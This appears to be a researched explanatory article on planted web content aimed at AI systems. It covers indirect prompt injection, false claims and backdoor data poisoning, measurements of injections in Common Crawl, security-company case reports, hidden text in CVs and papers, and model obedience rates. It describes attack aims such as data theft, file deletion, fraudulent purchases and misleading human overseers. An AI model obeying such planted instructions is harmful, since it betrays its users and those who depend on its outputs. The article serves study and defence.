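# Web content planted to steer future AI agents and training runs

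## What is planted content, and how does it reach an AI system?

Planted content is text that someone puts on the web to change how an AI system answers or acts, either when the system reads the text or after it is trained on it. A shop owner may want chatbots to recommend the shop. A government may want its account of a war to appear in their answers, and a thief may want an assistant to hand over its user's passwords. The term also covers jokes, and notes from publishers telling AI systems not to use their articles. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 12,000 confirmed instructions meant for AI systems, found in a search of 1.2 billion archived web addresses.

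The AI systems discussed here are all built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). AI search is a chatbot or search engine that looks up web pages and writes an answer from them. An AI agent can also take actions, such as browsing, running commands or sending messages.

### Orders and material in one stream

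When someone asks a chatbot to summarise a web page, the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page as one sequence of tokens. Developers add labels to mark who supplied each part, and they train their models to follow the user's instructions and treat the page only as information. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and no mechanism outside the model's training enforces them.

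Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for an instruction that sits in material an AI system reads and does not come from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a candidate's CV. If the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it, the model may follow that instruction, even though the recruiter supplied the CV only to be assessed.

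Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares the problem to the old telephone network, which carried voices and control signals on the same channel, so a caller could control the network by whistling into the handset. In the 1980s, a new signalling standard moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar weakness: text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent this by fixing in advance which part of a query is data. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be prevented as completely, because a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions to enforce. He advises designers to assume that someone will fool the model and to limit the harm it can then do.

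Experiments on models support the diagnosis, though not necessarily the pessimism. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that the passage's style affected this more than its label did. *ASIDE* (2025) cites earlier tests by Zverev and colleagues, in which no model reliably kept instructions and data apart, and proposes a change of design. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and in an ordinary model a given word produces the same numbers whether it appears in an instruction or in a document. *ASIDE* alters the numbers for data so that the two differ from the first step, and the altered models separated them better. The missing boundary may therefore be partly a result of how models are designed. Its absence also doesn't mean that models obey whatever they read,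 since compliance peaked at 8 per cent when Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models.

### Retrieval: reading a page at the time of use

Suppose a bakery owner writes on her website that her rye loaf has won the Silver Sieve, a national baking prize. Both the bakery and the prize are made up. Her sentence can reach a model through retrieval, when a system fetches the page to answer a question, or through training, when a model learns from a stored copy of it.

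The large developers run different programs for the two purposes. OpenAI's overview of its crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) lists GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search, and ChatGPT-User for pages that a user's question calls for. Anthropic's equivalents are ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. A site's owner can turn each of them away with a line in robots.txt, a file of requests to automated visitors, although OpenAI warns that these rules may not apply to visits prompted by a user. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has also honoured a more general signal that owners can use to refuse AI training. The baker wants her pages read, so she can leave all these controls unused. If her site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use the results of a single crawl for both search and training.

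Now a tourist asks an AI search service where to buy good bread in the town. The service searches its index, retrieves the bakery's page and several others, and places their text in the stream next to the tourist's question. The model then writes an answer, which may recommend "the award-winning bakery on the square" and link to the page as its source. This may not happen if the search doesn't return the page, other sites offer better material, or the model presents the prize only as the bakery's own claim. If the tourist had asked an agent to order a loaf, the false prize could also have led it to buy from this bakery.

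Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. The system will mention the false prize to the next tourist only if it fetches the page again, and the effect should stop once the baker deletes the sentence and the search index updates. The exception is a system that keeps notes between sessions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that text from a page can persist in such a memory.

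### Training: learning from a stored copy

The other route begins with a crawl, the automatic copying of web pages in bulk. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many also use Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of pages. The archive grows roughly every month, and its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages. The bakery's page may not be among them, since no crawl covers the whole web.

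Developers then turn the raw copies into training data, a process called curation. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes how one model's developers did this. They took Common Crawl pages up to October 2025 and extracted the main text, dropping menus and page code. They removed duplicates, pages from known malicious addresses, pages in languages other than English and Chinese, and repetitive or poor-quality text, and added a classifier for sensitive content. Finally, they scored the documents with language models adapted for the purpose and kept only those rated as high quality. They trained the model on 20.7 trillion tokens from the web and other sources.

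Several of these steps could remove the baker's page, for instance as thin advertising copy. But they filter for language, quality and safety, and none of them checks whether a prize exists, so a false sentence in a decent page about bread can pass them all.

A page that Common Crawl has archived can also end up in several training datasets. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) notes that Dolma 3 CC, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu all derive from that archive. Its developers combined these three datasets with other sources and discarded 11.6 per cent of the tokens as duplicates, most of them shared between the Common Crawl derivatives. Several teams may therefore each hold a copy of a sentence that the baker published only once.

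The next steps are clearest in models whose makers publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each training stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining, by far the largest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens more likely. The team then trained the models on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and after that on long documents. Post-training turned the models into assistants using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. Text from the open web enters mainly during pretraining, while post-training relies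 far more on material that developers have written, generated or selected for it.

If the bakery's sentence is included in pretraining data, the model becomes very slightly more likely to produce the bakery's name and the word "prize" together, but it does not store the sentence as a statement with a source. One sentence among trillions of tokens may well have no noticeable effect. A later section covers experiments with poisoned training data, which test how much is needed. If the sentence does have an effect, the model may credit the bakery with a prize long afterwards without visiting the site. Unlike a claim from a retrieved page, this one would have no link for a reader to check. Deleting the sentence from the website does not change the archived copies or any model that has already learned from them.

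### Instructions, claims and backdoor documents

So far, the baker has planted a false claim. She could instead have added a line asking AI assistants to recommend her bakery above its rivals. That would be a planted instruction, and it would work only on a system that can mistake text on a web page for an order.

The same system could still repeat the claim about the prize. A model that finds the Silver Sieve on a page and mentions it in an answer is doing what the user asked with bad material, not following an illegitimate order. False and slanted claims are therefore a separate problem, closer to the one journalists and librarians face, and progress against prompt injection does not by itself solve it. Such claims have the most influence in a data void, a topic with so little reliable material that whatever has been published dominates the search results. An invented prize creates its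 own data void, because no one has written a page explaining that the Silver Sieve does not exist.

The author of a backdoor document hopes that a model trained on it will behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears, and will then do something its developers never intended. This is a form of data poisoning, which means putting material into training data to change how the trained model behaves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a vast research literature studied the damage an attacker could do by altering a dataset, but assumed that the attacker could alter it. They examined that assumption, concluded that outsiders could have altered parts of ten popular datasets, and told the people who maintained them. They also wrote that they knew of no real attack of this sort on a web-scale dataset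 up to that time.

These categories describe the author's intent, but a page may also have effects its author did not plan. An instruction written for a browsing agent can end up in a crawl and become training text, and a claim meant for training can turn up in a search the following week.

### What "dormant" means

Planted content does nothing until an AI system reads it. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, uses the word "dormant" for instructions that lie in outside material and take effect only when a system takes them in. Whoever plants the content needs no access to that system. Greshake and colleagues made this central to their account of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places text where a system is likely to retrieve it and then waits for someone else's query.

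Someone who plants content also doesn't need to know which system will read the page, or when. The baker cannot tell whether her next automated visitor will be a search crawler, a shopping agent or a program collecting training data. Carlini and colleagues similarly observed that when a dataset is a list of web addresses, which each user downloads afresh, whoever controls a listed page does not have to know the date of the download. The page may even be used to train a model that does not exist yet. When *JoyAI-LLM Flash* appeared in April 2026, the newest web pages in its Common Crawl data were about six months old.

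A document that plants a backdoor has no effect until a crawler copies it and a model learns from it. Even then, the model doesn't show the behaviour until someone supplies the trigger. Much planted text will presumably never reach a system that acts on it.

### From search spam to agent traps

People were writing for machines long before chatbots. Spammers filled pages with text meant for search engines' ranking programs, hoping to place higher in the results. Some also used cloaking, which means showing different versions of a page to different visitors. Franklin and colleagues trace their own subject partly to research on spam and cloaking, some of it two decades old. Search-engine optimisation, the legitimate counterpart of search spam, now extends to AI systems too. Common Crawl tells businesses on its blog that they need to make sure their content exists in AI training data.

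In early 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, giving a wide public access to a chatbot that read web pages. That February, Greshake and colleagues published the first paper on indirect prompt injection, a concept they introduced and tested on Bing's chatbot and on their own applications built on the model GPT-4. They also listed possible consequences, including data theft, fraud, the spread of malicious software and distorted summaries. On 1 March the programmer Simon Willison drew attention to a demonstration in which text on an open web page made Bing's chatbot try to coax personal information out of its user. In *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, Willison (2023) called feeding chatbots arbitrary text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble".

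Some researchers have tested this on their own websites. In 2023 the computer scientist Mark Riedl added a note to his site, invisible to human visitors, asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. According to a press account quoted by the social-media user grishka, Bing's chatbot soon described him that way, but later stopped. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, used his home page to ask chatbots to include the word "cow" in their output. The journalist Kevin Roose later added flattering text and deliberate falsehoods to his own site. The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* reports that chatbots were praising him within days and repeating some of the falsehoods. These are anecdotes, and the conditions were favourable because a person's home page is an obvious place for a chatbot to look for information about them. Still, they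 show that an ordinary website owner with no access to a chatbot can change what it tells other people.

By 2026, Franklin and colleagues had sorted web content used to attack AI agents into six types, according to the part of the agent's work it targets.

| Type of trap | Target | What its author tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Exploit differences between what a machine processes and what a person sees |
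| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slant the agent's conclusions through wording and framing, without open commands |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Corrupt stored memories, reference collections or learned behaviour |
| Behavioural control | Action | Make the agent carry out explicit commands, such as sending out private data |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | Set off a collective failure, such as a rush on a scarce resource |
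| Human-in-the-loop | The human supervisor | Use the agent to mislead the person who oversees it |

The table may make the evidence for these traps look more settled than it is. Franklin wrote on the social network X that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. The paper is more cautious, describing some content injection and behavioural control traps as relatively well understood, but the systemic and human-in-the-loop types as more theoretical threats, expected to emerge as agents come to trade and work together in large numbers.

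## How much text aimed at AI systems is on the web, and who put it there?

Explicit written instructions are the only kind of planted content that researchers have counted across the web. False claims have no standard wording to search for, and backdoor documents can look like any other text. If the baker added a line asking AI assistants to recommend her shop, a search could find it, but none of the counts so far would include the prize she invented.

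Khodayari and colleagues made the most thorough count, searching roughly half of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl. Their sample held 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named web servers, each usually corresponding to one website).

### A search of 1.2 billion pages

The team first collected phrases that earlier papers, industry reports and public demonstrations had linked to prompt injection, such as those telling a model to drop its instructions, change its role or give up confidential data. Swapping in synonyms brought the list to 3,963 phrases. A program then searched every page for all of them at once. Collecting and processing the data took about four weeks, with 50 processes running in parallel.

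The search produced 27,860 matches on 999 hosts. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so two reviewers divided the matches between them and judged which worked as instructions to an automated reader and which only quoted or discussed such instructions. They grouped matches with the same wording and page structure, inspected samples, gave closely similar cases the same label, and examined the remaining unclear cases one by one. To check consistency, the team re-examined 200 entries from each reviewer's share and settled disagreements by discussion. They made one exception, accepting every match in the technical information that a server sends before a page, because such phrases have no ordinary reason to be there.

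They confirmed 12,075 instructions, 43 per cent of the matches, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. A program that opened 1,000 random pages a day would come across an affected page about once every four months.

How often an agent meets these instructions depends on which sites it visits. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply among those ranked below 100,000th. Sites for job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services had higher rates, even among some popular sites, so an agent that searches for jobs probably meets more of these instructions than one that checks flight times. The true rates must be higher than the measured ones, since a search for known English phrases misses unfamiliar wording, other languages and pages behind a login.

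### Pages, hosts and authors

The page rate and the host rate look similar, but they measure different things. The affected hosts had an average of 34 affected pages each. A site operator can put text on every page by adding one line to the server's settings, so a page count can count one person hundreds of times. On a jobs board, many strangers may each plant an instruction in their own listing, and a host count treats them all as one.

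Khodayari and colleagues therefore worked out who had introduced each of the instructions they found in Common Crawl.

| Who put the instruction there | Instructions | Share | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone supplying content to a platform, such as a job listing | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user, for example in a comment | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

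Site operators wrote four-fifths of the instructions, but on only 179 hosts. The 2,058 pages of listings and similar content could have anywhere from a few dozen to two thousand authors. If every listing had a different author, they would outnumber the operators by more than ten to one. The real number of authors is probably lower, since one employer can put the same line in hundreds of advertisements. Fewer than one instruction in fifty appeared in comments and other user posts, where a stranger could add an instruction to someone else's site.

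The team also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines and so reach servers that no web page links to. This added 3,312 confirmed instructions on 2,046 pages. These results can't show how common such instructions are, because the researchers searched only for responses that contained a suspicious phrase and have no count of those that didn't.

Including the extra finds would also skew the counts, because they add only about a fifth more pages but increase the number of hosts sevenfold, from 285 to 2,042. Much of that increase comes from a single instruction to repeat a fixed piece of text endlessly, which appears on 1,018 hosts, about half the hosts in the enlarged collection. A single software product or hosting company could produce this pattern by copying one setting to many machines, but the researchers did not trace the instruction's origin.

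To describe the instructions, rather than estimate how common they are, the team used the enlarged collection of 15,387. When the researchers grouped instructions that differed only in minor wording, they found 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95 per cent of all cases. The most frequent template, which asks for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts, so many site owners had evidently copied it from one another or from a common source. Other templates are frequent only because one site repeats them. Five of the ten templates that appear on the most pages were on just one or two hosts each. One of these tells AI systems to send their users to a particular website, and all 1,262 copies of it were on a single host. The researchers found no sign that the people using the same wording were working together.

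### Mostly out of sight

Few of the instructions were meant for human readers. About 70 per cent were in parts of a server's response that browsers never display. In January 2026 the researchers loaded the pages that had instructions in the displayable part and found another 2,703 instructions that a visitor could not see, which brought the invisible share to 87 per cent. They could confirm only 236, or 1.5 per cent, as visible. The rest had disappeared since October or were on pages that no longer loaded. Excluding those, about 98 per cent were invisible.

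Hiding text from human visitors is weaker evidence of bad intent than it may seem. Notes meant only for machines would clutter the page for people, and websites routinely include descriptions for search engines that visitors never see. The purpose of the text is better evidence, since a hidden instruction to praise a product is deceptive in a way that a hidden refusal of AI training is not.

### What the authors want

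Two researchers identified those purposes by reviewing groups of instructions with similar meanings and giving each group one or more labels. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some groups have more than one label.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or degrade its output | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
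| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Override the system's task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Improve the reputation or visibility of something | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Only 13 of the instructions were attempts at data theft, even though much of the research on prompt injection concerns stolen data. Nine were meant to make a model reveal its developer's instructions, and four to make it reveal secrets such as access keys. Another 157 instructions, which the researchers counted as disruption, contained harmful commands, such as to delete files or a database. The researchers judged purpose from the text alone, so they could not always tell a joke about deleting files from a serious attempt.

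Most of the disruption was much milder. In 95 per cent of cases the author wanted garbage in the output, such as random numbers, nonsense or endless repetition. Khodayari and colleagues class this as offensive, but much of it seems to serve as protection, judging by their host counts. Of the 2,042 hosts in the collection, 1,864 carried a disruptive instruction and 1,795 a protective one, so at least 1,617 carried both. Many of these hosts share the template that appears on a thousand machines, so the number of people who chose to combine the two is far smaller than 1,617. Still, individual notices also combine them. One demands random numbers and then declares that any company training a model on the site gives up its intellectual property.

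Earlier research cited by Khodayari and colleagues found that AI agents do not consistently follow a site's robots.txt file. A site owner might therefore add a line addressed to the model, which takes almost no effort and may still reach an agent that has ignored the file. Some owners want to keep personal details out of AI systems, and the researchers found privacy notices of this kind on 1,501 hosts. Others object to the use of their writing or images. Copyright notices were nearly as numerous as privacy notices but appeared on only 357 hosts, which the researchers consider consistent with larger publishers.

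Other instructions are meant to help people who run websites tell automated accounts and form submissions from real ones. The page's author asks any AI system reading it to do something a person would not, such as include an odd word in a reply. Khodayari and colleagues found such requests in forums, support chats, sign-up pages and job applications. In 598 cases the instruction was a trap, such as a request to contact an address where the page's author could record the agent's visit.

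Both the protective and the disruptive text are aimed mainly at crawlers and other programs that collect data. Khodayari and colleagues see this as a conflict between publishers and automated readers, and argue that publishers need a machine-readable and enforceable way to set conditions for AI use. Planted instructions don't meet that need well because models seldom obey them.

The attempts to improve something's reputation come closest to ordinary marketing. They include 1,040 instructions that promote a product or other content, as the baker's request for a recommendation would. Another 502 ask for positive reviews, and 542 ask AI systems to cite a page as an authority, though all 542 came from only two hosts.

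### Google's scan and the 32 per cent rise

*AI threats in the wild* (Brunner, Liu and Pande, April 2026) describes Google's scan of the same public archive. This scan also began by searching for known phrases. Google then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

They describe pranks, such as a line telling AI assistants to change their tone, and guidance that they consider helpful, such as a request to add context to a summary. Other site owners wanted AI systems to promote their business, and one of these texts seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Some tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. The two malicious categories were data theft and destruction.

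Google found little skill in the pages that tried to make AI systems steal data or delete files. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reports that some pages told AI systems to collect login details and network addresses and email them to the page's author. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025, and it thought the instructions to delete a user's files were unlikely to succeed. Most of the people behind these pages seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks.

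The scan's results match the main finding of Khodayari and colleagues, that theft is rare and much of the rest is defensive, promotional or silly. The two results are not fully independent, because both teams searched Common Crawl for familiar phrases. Both would have missed text that avoided those phrases, including any written by a careful attacker.

The scan's most quoted result is a 32 per cent rise in malicious finds between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no base count, so the figure is hard to interpret. It could describe a rise from 2,500 cases to 3,300, or one from 25 to 33, which could easily be chance. Google also did not say whether it counted instructions, pages or sites. Because so much of the text is repeated within sites, a single owner could have caused much of the rise by adding one line to a page template.

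Khodayari and colleagues found 13 attempts at theft and 157 harmful commands, at most 170 cases in total, in half of one crawl plus the two scanning services. This gives some reason to suspect that Google's base is small. Google's definitions and methods differ, so its base could be larger, but a few hundred seems more likely than many thousands.

Google's researchers read the rise as a sign of growing interest and expect attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated soon. They argue that more capable agents make better targets and that attackers can use AI to lower their costs. The forecast is reasonable, but the published trend behind it covers only three months.

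Common Crawl also leaves out most social media. Google said it would cover those sites in a separate study, which it does not appear to have published yet.

### Cases reported by security companies

Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, and the rival security company Forcepoint have both published examples of such pages from their own monitoring. Both companies sell protection against these pages, and neither says how many pages it examined. Their reports are evidence that certain kinds of planted text exist, but they can't show how common each kind is.

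The most serious case in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, is an advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its author put 24 separate instructions in the page, apparently to make an AI advertising checker approve the scam. Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and believes it was the first known attempt of this kind. It knows of no confirmed case of such an attempt working against a real advertising checker.

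Twelve further cases range from fraud to mischief. One site posed as a well-known betting brand and told AI systems it was the only trustworthy source. Others tried to make agents buy a subscription, order running shoes, donate or send the author 5,000 dollars. A spa sought only good reviews, and a blogger tried to get one word printed five million times.

Unit 42 grades each case by the harm that would follow if an AI system obeyed, regardless of how likely that harm is. A hidden comment telling a model to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if its author wasn't serious and no system would do it.

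In Unit 42's whole collection, instructions to produce irrelevant output make up 28.6 per cent, data destruction 14.2 per cent and attempts to get past AI moderation 9.5 per cent. Harmful commands of any kind make up only about 1 per cent of the collection of Khodayari and colleagues. The gap in visibility is even larger. Plain, visible text was the most common form in Unit 42's data, at 37.8 per cent, whereas Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 1.5 per cent of instructions as visible. The two groups used different definitions and looked at different parts of the web. Unit 42 doesn't explain how pages entered its collection, so its shares describe what the company detected and shouldn't be applied to the web as a whole.

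The article itself contains text aimed at AI systems. It opens with a note telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them, which is a sensible precaution.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (April 2026) describes ten live pages that Forcepoint found by searching for four common phrases. Two were meant to obtain money, one to obtain an access key, and one to get files deleted. Most of the others were meant to redirect users, promote someone or stop AI systems from answering. The request for 5,000 dollars is on a site that also appears in Unit 42's report, so adding the two companies' cases together would count it twice.

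Sewani takes the exact amount and step-by-step directions on that page as signs of an attack ready for immediate use. Some of his other examples are harder to see as attacks. One site owner asks AI systems to credit him by name and repeat the word "cows", much like Narayanan's experiment on his own home page. Another page says that the copyright owner has forbidden AI systems to respond and suggests a poem about corn instead. Sewani calls this impersonation of authority and a denial of service, but the owner may simply object to AI.

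He also infers from the similar wording on different sites that organised tools are involved. Copying is a simpler explanation, because a few templates account for most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and notes that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

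### Job applications

People also address AI systems in documents they send to a particular reader. These documents may not be on the open web, but they show how often people try to steer AI systems when they have something specific to gain.

In the largest study of this kind, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment platform hireEZ. They looked for text that a program extracts from the file but a person reading it can't see, and asked a language model whether each passage was a deliberate attempt to influence screening or a formatting accident. They flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1 per cent.

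More than 90 per cent of these CVs contained no instruction. The applicants had hidden lists of skills, requirements copied from job advertisements, or descriptions of experience, which are planted claims under the distinction drawn earlier. The shares that Zhang and colleagues report for their two datasets imply that roughly 140 CVs, or about one in 1,400, contained an instruction, such as an order to rate the applicant highly. That rate is still far higher than the one in 124,000 found for web pages. Unlike most website owners, applicants have a job at stake and good reason to think that a machine will read what they submit.

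Hidden keywords also predate chatbots. Applicants were already using them in 2019, presumably to influence software that matched CVs to advertisements by keyword. In the longer of the two datasets, the share of flagged CVs stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, but the last figure hardly supports that. They suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of being caught caused the fall, but they tested neither idea. In the other dataset, the estimated number of flagged CVs kept growing because applications grew faster than the flagged share fell.

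The 1 per cent figure is also uncertain. Manual checks suggested that 86 per cent of the flags were correct, which would reduce the total to about 1,750. The detector may also have missed some cases. The researchers found no hidden text in a sample of 100 CVs that two different detectors had passed, and they describe their estimate as a lower bound. But that result is compatible with hidden text in up to about 3 per cent of the CVs that passed, which is more than the share they found. The 1 per cent is best treated as a rough estimate for one platform. The data do not show whether hidden text helped anyone get an interview.

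Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions promoting a job candidate on the open web, spread across 23 hosts. Employers also plant text to catch applicants who let an AI agent apply for them, so the applicant and employer in a single application may each be writing text for the other's software.

### Scientific papers

Researchers have tried something similar with peer review, in which other experts judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors had hidden messages to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a public archive where scientists post their work, often before review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) searched for the known phrases and found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had.

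Ten of the 18 asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three supplied an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin found no cases on four other preprint archives or in published papers. He regards 18 as a minimum, since authors could include an instruction in the version they submit for review, which the public never sees, and remove it before publication. As with the security companies' examples, this is a count of known cases, and there is no total from which to calculate a rate.

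The messages can affect a review only if the reviewer uses AI, and some reviewers do, sometimes against the rules. Lin cites an estimate that AI substantially modified 6.5 to 16.9 per cent of the sentences in reviews for AI conferences after ChatGPT's release. Elsevier forbids reviewers to use AI, while Springer Nature allows limited use if they disclose it. One author defended the hidden text as a way to expose reviewers who break such rules.

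Lin rejects this defence. To catch a reviewer using AI, an author need only plant an instruction that leaves a recognisable mark, such as a request to review a different paper. Employers and forum owners who plant odd requests for bots do something similar. All 18 papers instead contained instructions that would benefit their authors. However, Lin doesn't assume that every author set out to cheat. The wording was often nearly identical, which suggests to him that authors had picked it up from one another. He calls planting these instructions a questionable research practice, a lesser charge than misconduct.

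It is doubtful that the messages helped them. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of one message, in which the AI reviewer gave the paper an enthusiastic review even without it. It is also unclear whether more authors have taken up the practice since. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a September 2026 review of the field, still cites Lin's 18 papers from July 2025 as its evidence that such attempts occur in public manuscripts.

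## How often do AI systems obey planted instructions?

Instructions planted on real web pages rarely work. When Khodayari and colleagues showed a sample of them to 13 language models, the models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 per cent. Attackers who can practise against models succeed much more often. In one 2026 test, an automated attacker succeeded in more than half of its attempts against a newly released system.

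### A test with instructions from real pages

The researchers removed duplicates from their collection, chose one page for each distinct instruction and drew 100 of these at random. They asked every model to summarise every page in four formats, for 400 trials per model. They read each response to see whether the model followed the planted instruction instead of summarising, and whether it pointed the instruction out. Because they removed duplicates, a rare instruction was as likely to be selected as one with thousands of copies. The results therefore reflect the range of wordings on the web better than what a model would typically encounter there.

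Eleven of the models were open, meaning anyone can download them, and came from families such as Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek. The other two were closed-source and run on their developers' servers.

| Models | Trials | Obeyed | Pointed out the instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models (3) | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 57 (4.8%) | 195 (16.2%) |
| Medium open models (5) | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 414 (20.7%) | 284 (14.2%) |
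| Large open models (3) | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 166 (13.8%) | 144 (12.0%) |
| Closed-source models (2) | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 201 (25.1%) | 31 (3.9%) |

Small models clearly obeyed planted instructions most often. The differences among the others come from only a few cases, and large models obeyed more often than medium ones, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

In six cases, a model recognised the planted instruction and followed it anyway. One switched to German, and another produced the requested output along with a warning about the page. A warning is just text the model writes, and writing it doesn't trigger anything that blocks the instruction. The model that switched to German may also have judged the change harmless. Six cases are few compared with the 838 trials in which a model pointed out the instruction, but developers can't treat a warning as proof that the model resisted.

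### Why the format of a page matters

The trials used four formats to pass a web page to a model. The simplest was the page's words with the code stripped out. The second was the full HTML, the code a browser uses to lay out the page. The third was the raw response, which adds the technical information that the server sends with the HTML. The fourth was a snapshot, a structured outline of the page as a browser displays it.

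| Format | Obeyed | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the high rate for plain text to the loss of the HTML code. Suppose the baker's page contains a hidden line addressed to AI assistants. In the HTML, the surrounding code shows that the line is separate from the article about bread and that browsers don't display it. Once a program has removed the code, the line is just another sentence after the one about the rye loaf, with less to mark it as untrustworthy. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a passage's style influences a model more than the label attached to it.

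The low rates for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading because they include failed trials. These formats are much longer than plain text, and some models, especially the small ones, could not process the whole page and failed before producing a summary. Such failures don't show that a model resisted the planted instruction. But excluding them raises the rate for HTML only to about 1.4 per cent, so they don't explain the whole gap. Snapshots also had a low rate of obedience, with few failures.

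Some formats may also leave out the instruction, so in some trials the model may not have received it. An instruction in the server's technical information reaches the model only in the raw response, and a snapshot may omit some of the text that a browser doesn't display. The experiment gives good reason to be wary of plain text, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between formats comes from the model's ability to use the page's structure.

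### From a percentage to a number of cases

At a rate of 0.6 per cent, a service that used closed-source models to summarise 10,000 pages, each containing a planted instruction, would produce about 60 summaries that followed the instruction. Only about one archived page in 124,000 contained a known instruction, so a service that read pages at random would have to read more than a billion to come across 10,000 of them.

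The figure of 60 is also a rough estimate. It comes from five cases in 800 trials, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2 and 1.5 per cent, or 20 to 150 summaries. The 0.6 per cent is also an average over the four formats. On plain text alone, medium, large and closed-source models obeyed between 2.4 and 3.4 per cent of the time, so a service that strips its pages to plain text might produce at least 240 such summaries.

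These numbers are not forecasts for AI agents, because the trials tested a single task and gave the models no tools to act on what they read. A real agent may have protections that the test lacked, or it may read many pages during a long job and have more chances to obey a planted instruction. Khodayari and colleagues say that the rate could be higher or lower in other settings, and they did not measure whether an instruction that alters a summary would also alter an agent's later actions. Many of the 100 instructions were probably harmless, since requests for random numbers and similar nonsense dominate the collection they came from.

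### Attacks by experts

Most planted instructions on the open web are fixed sentences copied from site to site, and the people who plant them often cannot tell whether they worked. Khodayari and colleagues think this probably contributes to the low success rate. Professional testers, by contrast, try an attack on a model, see how it fails and revise it.

Developers publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, includes a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. Gray Swan developed the benchmark with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. It contains 1,804 attacks from the contests, chosen because they worked on many models. The attacks cover 37 realistic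 scenarios and are meant to make an agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a computer system or spend money.

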